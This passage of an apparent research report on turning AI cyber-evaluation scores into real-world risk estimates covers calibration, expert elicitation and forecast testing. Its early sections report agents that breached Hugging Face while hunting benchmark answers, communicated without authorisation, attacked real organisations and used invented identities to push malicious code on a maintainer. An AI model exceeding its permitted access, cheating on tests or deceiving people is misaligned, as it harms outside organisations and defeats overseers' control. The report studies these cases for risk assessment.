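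Canada's government was the most cautious, saying that unauthorised activity in its networks "appears" to have involved AI tools, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). After detecting that activity, officials found a breach of the system that issues export permits. The foreign minister's statement links AI to the wider activity but does not directly say that an agent broke into the permit system. BetaKit's headline, *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*, goes further and links AI to that breach. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, so its consequences are better established than AI's part in it.

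### Intrusions that agents began themselves

Misuse evaluations concern harm that a person directs, but in July 2026 agents attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. Such incidents can still be evidence of hacking ability, because breaking into a company takes the same skill whoever had the idea. How often they happen is a different matter, since it depends on two probabilities:

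P(intrusion) = P(agent attempts it) × P(success | attempt)

If a criminal instructs an agent to attack, the agent will almost certainly try unless it refuses. The rate of unprompted intrusions depends partly on how often agents try without being told to, so it does not predict how often the criminal would succeed.

In the most serious incident, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased model running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym.

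OpenAI had difficulty recognising who was responsible even with full access to the agents' records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its own agents had attacked Hugging Face only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that the company had already done so. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed earlier warning signs and that its agents had reached other outside systems. The number of incidents depends on how a researcher groups these events.

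Outsiders have examined this case more closely than GTG-1002. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices and state that, apart from what they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 7 and 13 July, so the investigation is weaker evidence about what happened before or after.

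About 1,200 agents took part in unauthorised communication during that week, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. The agents shared what they learned, so they do not count as 1,200 separate attempts. Even without sharing, a large number of agents can make a success much more likely. If each agent had an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way in, at least one of the 1,200 would succeed about 70% of the time (1 − 0.999^1200). When agents communicate, the whole group can then use what one agent discovers. A test that runs one agent at a time does not measure this.

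OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) argues that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe, although OpenAI is assessing its own protections here. If OpenAI is right, the incident is better evidence of what a model can do without safeguards than of what an ordinary customer could do with it.

The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. If a faulty setup led the models to treat those organisations as their assigned targets, the breaches are evidence of skill but not of a willingness to break rules. They show that such intrusions are possible, but estimating their rate would require a count of comparable tests.

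AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) does give the total number of runs for its incident that month. Across 122 runs, seven models attempted the same kind of challenge on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it.

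| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The intervals are too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 recorded actions belonged to a single line of activity. A mistake in some of the instructions also led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits. AISI does not know how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, or when the main agent understood its actions were real.

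These rates count the agents' attempts, whether or not they succeeded. The most serious attempts failed, partly because a human maintainer rejected the code. That rejection is small but useful evidence of how a real person responds to an agent, which a simulated victim cannot provide. AISI adds that several attempts nearly succeeded.

### Comparing incidents with sandbox scores

Researchers can check a sandbox score against an incident only if both involve the same model. Few of these incidents have a matching score.

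| Event | Who began the attack | Sandbox result for the same model | What the event shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | None, as Anthropic does not name the version | Possibility, and a rough success rate for one campaign |
| Vapor Panda | People | None, as press reports name only "DeepSeek" and an unidentified model | Possibility, with a success rate anywhere from 4.5% to 70% |
| South Korean banks | A person | None cited for DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Possibility |
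| European Commission | Unknown attackers | None, as officials named no model | Possibility of an attack with AI help |
| British and Canadian governments | Unknown attackers | None, as officials named no model | Neither, until investigators publish firmer evidence of AI's role |
| Hugging Face | Agents | None for the main model | Possibility |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Agents, during faulty tests | Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 9.1% of AISI's runs, which is not a hacking score | Possibility |
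| AISI's incident, GPT-5.6 Sol | An agent | No success on Zero Energy, 85% on Irregular's exploitation tasks | Frequency of unauthorised attempts in one test |
| AISI's incident, Mythos 5 | Agents | None in the incident report | Frequency of unauthorised attempts in one test |

The main model in the Hugging Face incident was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run on Zero Energy. Models of similar size can differ in ability, and the two targets had different defences, so the contrast does not show that the range underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol. But it is a reason not to treat one agent's failure on a hard range as evidence that many cooperating agents could not enter a real company.

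When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 campaign, it compared the campaign with a trend from evaluations, in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. A single campaign is consistent with that trend, but it would be just as consistent with a doubling time of three months or a year. Testing the trend would require comparable records from several periods, including the number of attempts in each.

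News coverage can suggest a closer match between evaluations and incidents than the evidence supports. The Straits Times' article on Zero Energy, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), mentions the three government attacks, but none of the three governments had named an OpenAI model. According to the FBI alert, attackers who use ARTEX mostly run it on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they are capable and cheap, and apparently help when an attacker describes the work as security testing.

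Evaluators could therefore learn more about current attacks by testing DeepSeek Flash inside ARTEX than by running more tests of the newest OpenAI model. The test should include the scaffold because, as Anthropic argues from its own misuse records, the software attackers build around a model will increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers from the rest.

Better incident records would also help. METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These facts would let a researcher find or run the matching sandbox test. Estimating a success rate would also require the number of comparable attempts that failed. Developers could publish that number from their own records without naming any victim.

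## Converting sandbox scores into real-world estimates

Calibration means fitting the relation between sandbox scores and real outcomes, so that an evaluator can estimate how often an agent with a given score would succeed against real targets. It requires records of failed attempts as well as successful ones. Incident reports omit most failures, so these records have to come mainly from authorised live tests such as the ARTEMIS study.

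### From a score to a probability

The evaluator first chooses an outcome, which must be specific enough to judge as a definite yes or no for every attack. "Administrator control of the firm's network within five days" is specific enough, but "serious harm" is not.

The next choice is the function that turns a score into a probability. Subtracting a fixed number of points is simple, but taking 30 points off a score of 20% gives an impossible −10%. A logistic function avoids this by working with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the logit, can take any value, and converting it back always gives a probability between 0% and 100%. Statisticians call a transformation of this kind a link function. A suitable form is

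logit(real success) = a + b × logit(sandbox success) + c × D + k × S

D is 1 if security staff respond to alerts and 0 if nobody does. S is 1 if an experienced hacker directs the agent and 0 if a novice does. The values in the table are invented.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Real log-odds for an agent that scores 50% in the sandbox, with a novice operator and no defenders | −1.0 | Real success rate of 27% |
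| b | How closely the real odds follow the sandbox odds | 0.8 | Doubling the sandbox odds raises the real odds by 74% |
| c | Effect of defenders | −1.5 | The odds fall by 78% |
| k | Effect of an experienced operator | 0.7 | The odds double |

With these values, an agent that scores 80% in the sandbox would succeed in 53% of real attacks when a novice directs it and there are no active defenders. With defenders, it would succeed in 20% of attacks under a novice and 33% under an experienced operator. If b were 0, the sandbox score would be useless for prediction. The formula assumes that defenders cut every agent's odds by the same proportion. If they hinder weak agents more than strong ones, the evaluator needs to add a term that multiplies D by the score.

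Software fits the coefficients by searching for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. A common but disputed rule of thumb is to have at least ten successes and ten failures for each coefficient other than the constant, so this formula would need about 30 of each. The number of agents also matters, because sixty attacks by three agents provide only three sandbox scores from which to estimate b.

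Perfect scores are also a problem, because a success rate of 100% has infinite odds. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy would then give odds of 25 (12.5/0.5), but 100 successes in 100 runs would give odds of 201. The result depends more on the number of runs than on the agent, so it would be better to use a harder range or a measure such as time to completion.

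Chance variation in the scores also flattens the curve. If only 54% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between agents, the estimate of b will be about 0.43 when its true value is 0.8. The evaluator can still apply the flattened curve to new scores that are equally noisy, but it will give wrong answers for scores from a longer and more reliable test.

Finally, the evaluator estimates how uncertain the forecast is. They draw many sets of coefficients compatible with the data, along with many plausible values for the agent's true sandbox success rate, and calculate a forecast from each draw. The middle 95% of these forecasts form the interval. In the example with defenders and a novice, a standard error of 0.6 in the log-odds would give the 20% forecast an interval from 7% to 45%.

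### Tuning the simulation

The logistic curve leaves the sandbox as it is and corrects its output. When the sandbox simulates people, the evaluator can also adjust the simulation until it behaves more like the real world. Economists do this with simulated minimum distance, which Jakob Grazzini and Matteo Richiardi set out for agent-based models in 2015. The modeller picks several summary statistics, measures them in real data, runs the simulation with many different parameter settings, and keeps the setting that gives the smallest

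distance(θ) = Σ wᵢ × (rᵢ − sᵢ(θ))²

Here θ stands for the parameters, rᵢ is a real statistic, sᵢ(θ) is the same statistic in the simulation, and wᵢ is its weight. Statistics that can be estimated precisely from the real data usually get more weight.

In the earlier marketplace example, 20% of buyers pay at first contact. The two unknown parameters are the share of buyers who are susceptible to a scam and the chance that a susceptible buyer pays each time a fraudster writes. We now assume that real records also show that 39% pay within five messages. The table gives the distance in squared percentage points, with equal weights.

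| Susceptible buyers | Chance of paying per message | Pay at first contact | Pay within five messages | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 67% | 784 |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 361 |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 39% | 0 |

The first two rows are the versions compared earlier, and the second statistic rules out both. In general, the modeller needs at least as many informative statistics as unknown parameters.

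Chance affects every run, so the modeller has to average several runs at each setting. Otherwise the search may pick a setting that did well by luck. Grazzini and Richiardi also require the simulated statistics to settle at values that do not depend on where the run started. A social platform in the middle of a week-long influence campaign may not meet this condition, though an ordinary marketplace may.

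### The discrepancy term

Simulated minimum distance finds the best parameters for the simulation as its designers built it. If the simulation lacks something important, the search will distort those parameters to compensate.

Suppose a simulation assumes that every network has a usable route to the goal and that defenders have a chance d of stopping the agent at each step. The agent then completes n steps with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Suppose the true value of d is 2%, but 30% of real networks have no usable route. Real ten-step attacks then succeed about 57% of the time (0.7 × 0.98¹⁰). An evaluator who doesn't know about the missing routes would attribute every failure to the defenders and estimate d at 5.4%.

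With 100 attacks at that success rate, the 95% interval for d runs from 3.9% to 7.2%, and with 10,000 it runs from 5.3% to 5.6%. More data narrows the interval but doesn't bring the estimate closer to 2%. Because of this error, the fitted simulation predicts a 19% success rate for 30-step attacks, when the true rate is 38%.

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan dealt with this problem by adding a term for the simulation's own error:

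real result = ρ × simulation(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

The conditions x might include the length of the attack. θ again stands for the unknown parameters, ρ is a scaling factor and ε is random error. The discrepancy δ(x) is the systematic difference that remains even with the best parameters, and it can vary with x. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as an unknown smooth curve. They start with a range of plausible curves and parameter values, then use the real results to narrow both together.

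In the example, a d of 2% with a large discrepancy fits the results of the ten-step attacks as well as a d of 5.4% with no discrepancy. The method would therefore give a wide interval for d, which could include the true value. To narrow the interval, the evaluator needs results from attacks of other lengths or separate evidence on detection, such as from playing recorded attacks back to a security team.

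Adding a discrepancy term does not guarantee accurate estimates. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) tested this with a deliberately simple model of a machine, and they recovered the machine's true efficiency reliably only when they also supplied realistic information about the shape of the discrepancy. A discrepancy estimated on small firms with no security staff also gives little guidance about large firms with a full security team.

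### Correcting many simulated results with a few real ones

An evaluator who wants only one number, the average success rate of one agent across a population of targets, can use a simpler method. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. It takes the average of many cheap predictions and corrects it by the average error in a small sample where the truth is known:

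corrected rate = average of all sandbox results + average of (live result − sandbox result) in the matched pairs

In an invented example, an agent attacks simulated copies of 1,000 firms and succeeds against 62% of them. The evaluator then picks 20 of these firms at random and, with their consent, runs the same agent against their real networks. The agent succeeded against 12 of the 20 copies but only 7 of the real networks. The simulated success rate for these firms was therefore 25 percentage points too high (60% − 35%), and subtracting that error from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 37% for all 1,000 firms.

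The precision of this estimate depends on how many individual pairs disagree. The 95% half-width, the distance from the estimate to either end of its interval, is

1.96 × √(variance of sandbox results / 1,000 + variance of paired differences / 20)

If the results for the copy and the real network differ at five firms, the agent must have succeeded only against the copy at all five. If they differ at nine, it succeeded only against the copy at seven and only against the real network at two.

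| Method | Estimate | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Live tests alone | 35% | 21 points |
| Corrected sandbox, 5 pairs disagree | 37% | 19 points |
| Corrected sandbox, 7 pairs disagree | 37% | 24 points |
| Corrected sandbox, 9 pairs disagree | 37% | 27 points |

Used this way, the sandbox adds information only if the paired differences vary less than the live results do. In the example, they vary less only when five pairs disagree. When seven or nine pairs disagree, the evaluator would get a better estimate by ignoring the 1,000 simulations.

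Even with five, the gain is small. About 24 live tests alone would also give a half-width of 19 points, so the 1,000 simulations add about as much precision as four extra live tests.

A later version of the method, by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic, gives the sandbox results less weight when they track the live results poorly. With the best weight, the half-width is about 17 points when five pairs disagree and 21 when nine do, so a poor sandbox no longer makes the estimate appreciably worse. With many simulations, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between sandbox and live results. The correlation is 0.60 with five disagreements, which reduces the variance by about 36%, and 0.17 with nine, which reduces it by about 3%. Halving the number of live tests needed would require a correlation of about 0.71.

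This correlation is across targets rather than across agents. The sandbox results have to indicate which firms the agent would breach, so the evaluator needs a copy of each firm's network rather than one invented network. A sandbox that the agent always breaches doesn't help, because it gives the same result for every firm.

The 20 live targets must also be a random sample of the 1,000, and volunteers may not be. With so few pairs, the half-widths are rough. The correction applies only to the agent tested, so a new model needs new pairs. A logistic curve can extend to new agents, but only if they follow the same relation as the agents used to fit it.

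### Asking experts what a score implies

Most agents have fewer than 20 matched tests, so researchers rely on expert elicitation, a structured way to collect judgements and turn them into probabilities. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* for the step of an attack in which a criminal group that has already tricked someone at a large company creates and installs malware.

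The researchers told cyber security experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters. They then showed the experts five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Each expert made estimates alone, joined one of two discussions, and then estimated again.

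The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. For the hardest task, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, and both experts in the other group gave 38%.

The groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Members of the first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them greatly. Members of the second thought real malware work involves many connected problems that puzzles leave out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles would not settle this disagreement. They recommend tests that measure the step itself, such as trials that compare people with and without AI.

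The five answers are also not fully independent. On the fourth task, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after talking with two colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. Discussion pulled estimates together within each group, so the study provides closer to two independent opinions than five. The workshop also lasted only two hours, and some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

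### Nine models of cyber risk

SaferAI, the organisation behind that pilot, later extended the approach to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapon designs. Other models cover ransomware, data theft and sabotage of electricity networks. Each one estimates

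yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × loss per success

To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they first estimated the risk without AI from industry surveys, police reports and past cases. Nine of the steps could fail, and their estimated chances of success range from 50% for getting malicious code to run to 90% for collecting data. Multiplying these gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. If 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year and each success causes a loss of about $0.8 million, the estimated yearly loss is about $102 million.

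Small changes compound when the probabilities are multiplied. If AI raised each of the nine probabilities by a tenth of its value, the overall probability would rise from 6.4% to about 15%. An expert who overestimated each probability by the same proportion would overestimate the overall probability by just as much.

The researchers compared part of this baseline with outside data. If every ransomware affiliate (a criminal who rents the software from its makers) earned about as much as those in the model, they would collect about $600 million a year in total. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the baseline, but it is not evidence of how much AI adds.

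To estimate that addition, they linked each uncertain factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench (a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards). Nine experts then took part in a Delphi study, in which people estimate separately, discuss their reasons and estimate again. For each of the 50 combinations of ten factors and five tasks, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

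The work was so demanding that the experts covered only the small-business ransomware model. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are weak. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although one of the nine models covers phishing. The team linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of its tasks involve encryption, but acknowledged that the connection is probably slight.

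Even placing a model on the BountyBench scale required a large approximation. The best agent had found five of the flaws, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's ranking from easiest to hardest. The team added up these positions and treated the agent as equivalent to one that could find all of the first 14, though it had found only two of those, plus three much harder ones.

The last stage was a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Each time, all the values come from the same expert, which matters when some experts are consistently more worried than others. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors and another thinks it changes none. Taking one expert at a time gives a 16-fold increase or no increase, with an average of 8.5. Mixing their answers at random would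 give an average of about 5 and make the extremes rare.

### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected loss. AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise it much further. The reason for the increase varied by model: AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made attacks more successful or more costly to victims. AI has advanced greatly since October 2025, so the estimates that assume perfect benchmark scores are probably closer to the current risk than the estimates for that month.

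In the other two models, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the loss. According to Murray and colleagues, this happened because the simulated experts argued that unreliable tools would slow down skilled attackers, and because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, a baseline loss that is usually $1 million but occasionally enormous might average $3 million. Replacing it with a narrow range around $1.2 million lowers the average, even though the typical loss has gone up. At least part of the apparent benefit therefore comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

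Only the small-business ransomware model used both human and simulated experts. The two groups' estimates of probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times as large. Either group could be more accurate, but if the human experts are, the other eight models, which relied on simulated experts, may seriously understate the risk.

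The ranges are very wide even when all the estimates come from simulated experts.

| AI capability | Yearly loss from small-business ransomware, 5th to 95th percentile | Most likely value |
|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $103 million |
| Solves every task in both benchmarks | $30 million to $2.9 billion | $196 million |

The two ranges overlap almost entirely. Some of the uncertainty, such as that about a firm's recovery costs, affects both rows, so the ratio between the two amounts may be better known than either amount. The researchers therefore suggest using the results to compare and prioritise risks, and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

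Not all the human experts judged their own uncertainty well either. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the answer's distance from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

### Judgement is not outcome data

A serious objection to all these estimates is that they are based on experts' beliefs about attacks rather than data from actual attacks. Experts can agree and still be wrong, and the Monte Carlo simulation carries their errors into its results.

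Murray and colleagues accept that no objective data link benchmark scores to changes in real risk, but they defend using expert judgement to estimate those changes. They argue that controlled trials would be better but are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking an espionage target. Trials can also measure only existing systems, whereas experts can consider future models. Murray and colleagues add that the nuclear industry uses expert judgement too, that combining several experts' judgements through a structured process limits individual bias, and that publishing the numbers lets critics identify exactly where they disagree.

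This is a good reason to make the estimates, but not to trust their size. Nuclear engineers can combine judgement with decades of failure records for pumps and valves, but the AI estimates have no equivalent data. A structured process also does little to correct a bias that all the experts share. It does help critics, however. The pilot narrowed a vague dispute about AI and malware to whether puzzle-solving carries over to messy work, which a trial could answer.

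The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's abilities, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Safeguards and better defenses could both reduce the loss, so the results suit a worst case better than a forecast of what will happen after a company releases an AI system.

### Combining judgement with new evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using Bayesian networks to incorporate outcome data as it becomes available. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether a firm has monitoring, and arrows lead from each node to the nodes it influences. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. SaferAI's nine models are simple Bayesian networks that start with benchmark scores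 and end with yearly losses.

When a user enters evidence at one node, the software updates the probabilities at the others. Suppose half of all firms have monitoring, and an agent succeeds against 10% of monitored firms and 50% of unmonitored ones. If an attack succeeded and nothing else is known about the victim, the probability that the firm had no monitoring rises from 50% to 83% (0.25/0.30).

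Under the proposal, evaluators would also count expert opinion as a number of imaginary cases. Suppose experts expect an agent to succeed in 70% of attacks, and the evaluator counts their opinion as ten cases, with seven successes and three failures. If 20 live tests then produce 7 successes, the combined estimate is 47% (14/30). Counting the opinion as 100 cases would instead give 64% (77/120). The weight given to expert opinion can therefore affect the estimate more than the live tests do, so evaluators should choose it before they see the results.

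*Toward Risk Thresholds* presents Bayesian networks as an alternative to Monte Carlo simulation, which it describes as usually needing established historical data. But SaferAI combines the two, drawing Monte Carlo samples from a Bayesian network that experts filled in. The paper also lists coping with scarce data as an advantage of the networks. A network can produce a probability from very little data, but that probability is no more accurate than the judgements behind it. The limitations listed in the paper include that there may be too little data for a complex network, that industry reports may exaggerate some threats to sell products, and that researchers would have to keep revising the network's structure.

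A network may be most immediately useful for showing which measurements would reduce the uncertainty most. In SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, with the AI of October 2025, the 95th percentile for the probability of success is about 34 times the 5th. This ratio is about 16 for the number of criminal groups and 8 for the number of attempts each group makes. Sandbox scores and matched live tests could narrow the range for the probability of success, but not for the other two factors. If the factors vary independently, knowing the probability of success exactly would reduce the ratio for the yearly loss from about 200 to about 50.

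## Testing the estimates on cases not used to build them

A more exact probability of success is useful only if it holds for attacks that nobody has tried yet. Evaluators test this by leaving some cases out of the fitting, predicting their results, and comparing the predictions with what happens.

### Why a good fit proves little

A formula with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any past results. The logistic curve in the previous section has four coefficients, so it could usually reproduce the live success rates for four combinations of agent, defence and operator exactly, even if the sandbox score had no bearing on real success.

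Trying many predictors causes the same problem. Suppose researchers have live results for ten agents and compare them with 50 sandbox measures, such as commands per minute or time to the first milestone. Even if the measures are independent of each other and unrelated to real success, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will have a correlation of 0.7 or stronger with the live results, positive or negative. The researchers could honestly report that measure as a good predictor, but it would probably fail on the next ten agents.

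### Which cases to hold out

| Cases held out | Claim the test can support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Later models | The relation will hold for the next release | Fit on models released by June, predict those released from July |
| Networks | The relation applies to organisations nobody has tested | Fit on ten firms, predict results at five others |
| Defences | The predictor can handle a protection that is new to it | Fit on firms without decoy machines, predict results at firms that have them |
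| Another kind of misuse | The score reflects a general ability to carry out harmful tasks | Fit on hacking, predict fraud |

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a predictor will pass the others. It could be accurate for next year's models on familiar networks and badly wrong about a firm that keeps everything in the cloud. Predicting another kind of misuse is probably the hardest test, because hacking depends mainly on flaws in software, while fraud depends on whether a person trusts a message.

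Researchers often pick held-out cases at random, which overstates a predictor's accuracy when the cases resemble one another. Suppose agents attack each of 20 networks ten times, and every attack succeeds on half the networks and fails on the other half. If the researchers hold out 40 of the 200 attacks at random, every network will almost certainly still have some attacks in the fitting data. A predictor that only looks up how those attacks ended would get all 40 right, but it would be right only half the time on a new network.

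Models resemble one another too. The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview presumably share most of their training, so a relation that fits one and predicts the other may still fail for another developer's model. Holding out whole groups, such as every attack on a network or every model from one developer, addresses this. The number of groups, not the number of attacks, then limits what the test can show.

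Leaving out one past model at a time can also be too easy a test. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was removed. The next two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded the trend. AISI could not have learned from the check whether the trend would continue, because it tested only whether any single model was responsible for the past trend. For claims about future models, evaluators should fit the relation on models released before a certain date, predict the results for later ones, then move the date forward and repeat.

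Evaluators can use held-out cases only once. If they adjust the predictor after seeing the results, those cases become part of the fitting data, so evaluators need new ones to test the adjusted predictor.

### Recording and scoring a forecast

Before the test, the evaluator writes down a probability of success for each type of attack, with an interval, as well as the definition of success and the rules for unclear cases. Someone outside the team should keep a dated copy. One unclear case is a run that is interrupted, as when an infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. An evaluator who decides afterwards whether such a run counts could change the result.

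After the test, the evaluator can calculate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability that attack i succeeds, oᵢ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and N is the number of attacks. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The evaluator also calculates interval coverage, the share of results that fall inside the forecast intervals. If the intervals are well calibrated, about 80% of results should fall inside the 80% intervals.

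In an invented example, an evaluator fits a predictor to data from organisations that run their own servers. The evaluator then forecasts how often a new agent will succeed against five types of organisation, two of which rely on cloud services. Twenty organisations of each type agree to one attack each. The forecast intervals allow for both uncertainty about the true success rate and chance variation in 20 attacks. The baseline forecast for every type is 40%, the average success rate in the earlier data.

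| Type of target | Forecast | 80% interval | Result | Brier score, predictor | Brier score, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 60% | 40–80% | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Law firms with security staff | 20% | 5–40% | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Clinics with old computers | 80% | 60–95% | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Cloud-based firms | 40% | 20–60% | 15 of 20 (75%) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
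| Cloud-based firms with security staff | 10% | 0–25% | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Average | | | | 0.234 | 0.274 |

For the shops, 14 attacks have a squared error of 0.16 (0.4²) and six have 0.36 (0.6²), for an average of 0.22. Even a forecaster who knew all five success rates in advance would have scored 0.195, because nobody could tell which individual attacks would succeed. The predictor therefore removed about half of the baseline's avoidable error.

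The predictor did better than the baseline on organisations with their own servers (0.19 against 0.28) but worse on cloud-based firms (0.30 against 0.27), a difference the average does not show. The evaluator therefore has some support for using the predictor on networks like those in the original data, but should not use it for cloud-based firms until it has been refitted and tested again.

Three of the five results fell inside their intervals, when about four should have. Even with well-judged intervals, three or fewer results would fall inside 26% of the time, so five forecasts are too few to show that the evaluator was overconfident. With 50 such forecasts, the probability of 30 or fewer results falling inside would be about one in a thousand. The direction of the errors is more informative here, because both misses were underestimates for cloud-based firms.

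A constant forecast is an easy baseline to beat, so evaluators should also compare their estimates with forecasts based on the uncorrected sandbox score and on the model's release date. If the release date predicts real success as well as a cyber range does, the range adds nothing to the forecast, although it may still show how an agent attacks.

### How simulated economies have fared

Economists have more experience with these tests. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, by Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), compared a simulation of a small open economy with two standard kinds of model. Vector autoregressions predict series such as growth and inflation from the recent values of those series. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models derive the series from a theory of how households and firms plan ahead. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review of the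 field, reports that the simulation represented Austria's economy at a one-to-one scale and could compete with both in predicting data not used to build it.

That is good evidence that a detailed simulation can forecast, but not that it forecasts better than simpler methods. In an earlier working paper, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) claimed that their model could "significantly outperform" the standard models in the long run. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, the published version, claims in its abstract only that the model can compete with them.

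Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, extended Poledna's model and tested it on 38 countries. They added a housing market and more varied households, and fitted the parameters that the data did not determine directly, mainly those that govern how firms set production targets. They then forecast growth, inflation, investment and two kinds of consumption over three years. In 33 of the 38 countries, their model had a lower error on all five measures than both Poledna's model and a simple autoregression, which predicts each series from its own last value.

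This is a stronger test than one on a single country, but it amounts to fewer than 38 independent tests because the same recessions and price shocks affect many countries at once. For each country and starting date, Wiese and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the observed data are under two models. This second comparison was less one-sided, with 65% of the Bayes factors favouring the new model over Poledna's.

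*BeforeIT.jl* (2025) presents software for such simulations, including a procedure that misuse researchers could borrow. Its example starts forecasts in every quarter from 2010 to 2019 for Italy, Austria and Spain, and compares their errors with those of an autoregression. A Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the difference in squared errors is larger than chance would explain. The software also tests whether the forecasts are consistently too high or too low, and allows for errors in neighbouring quarters that tend to be similar.

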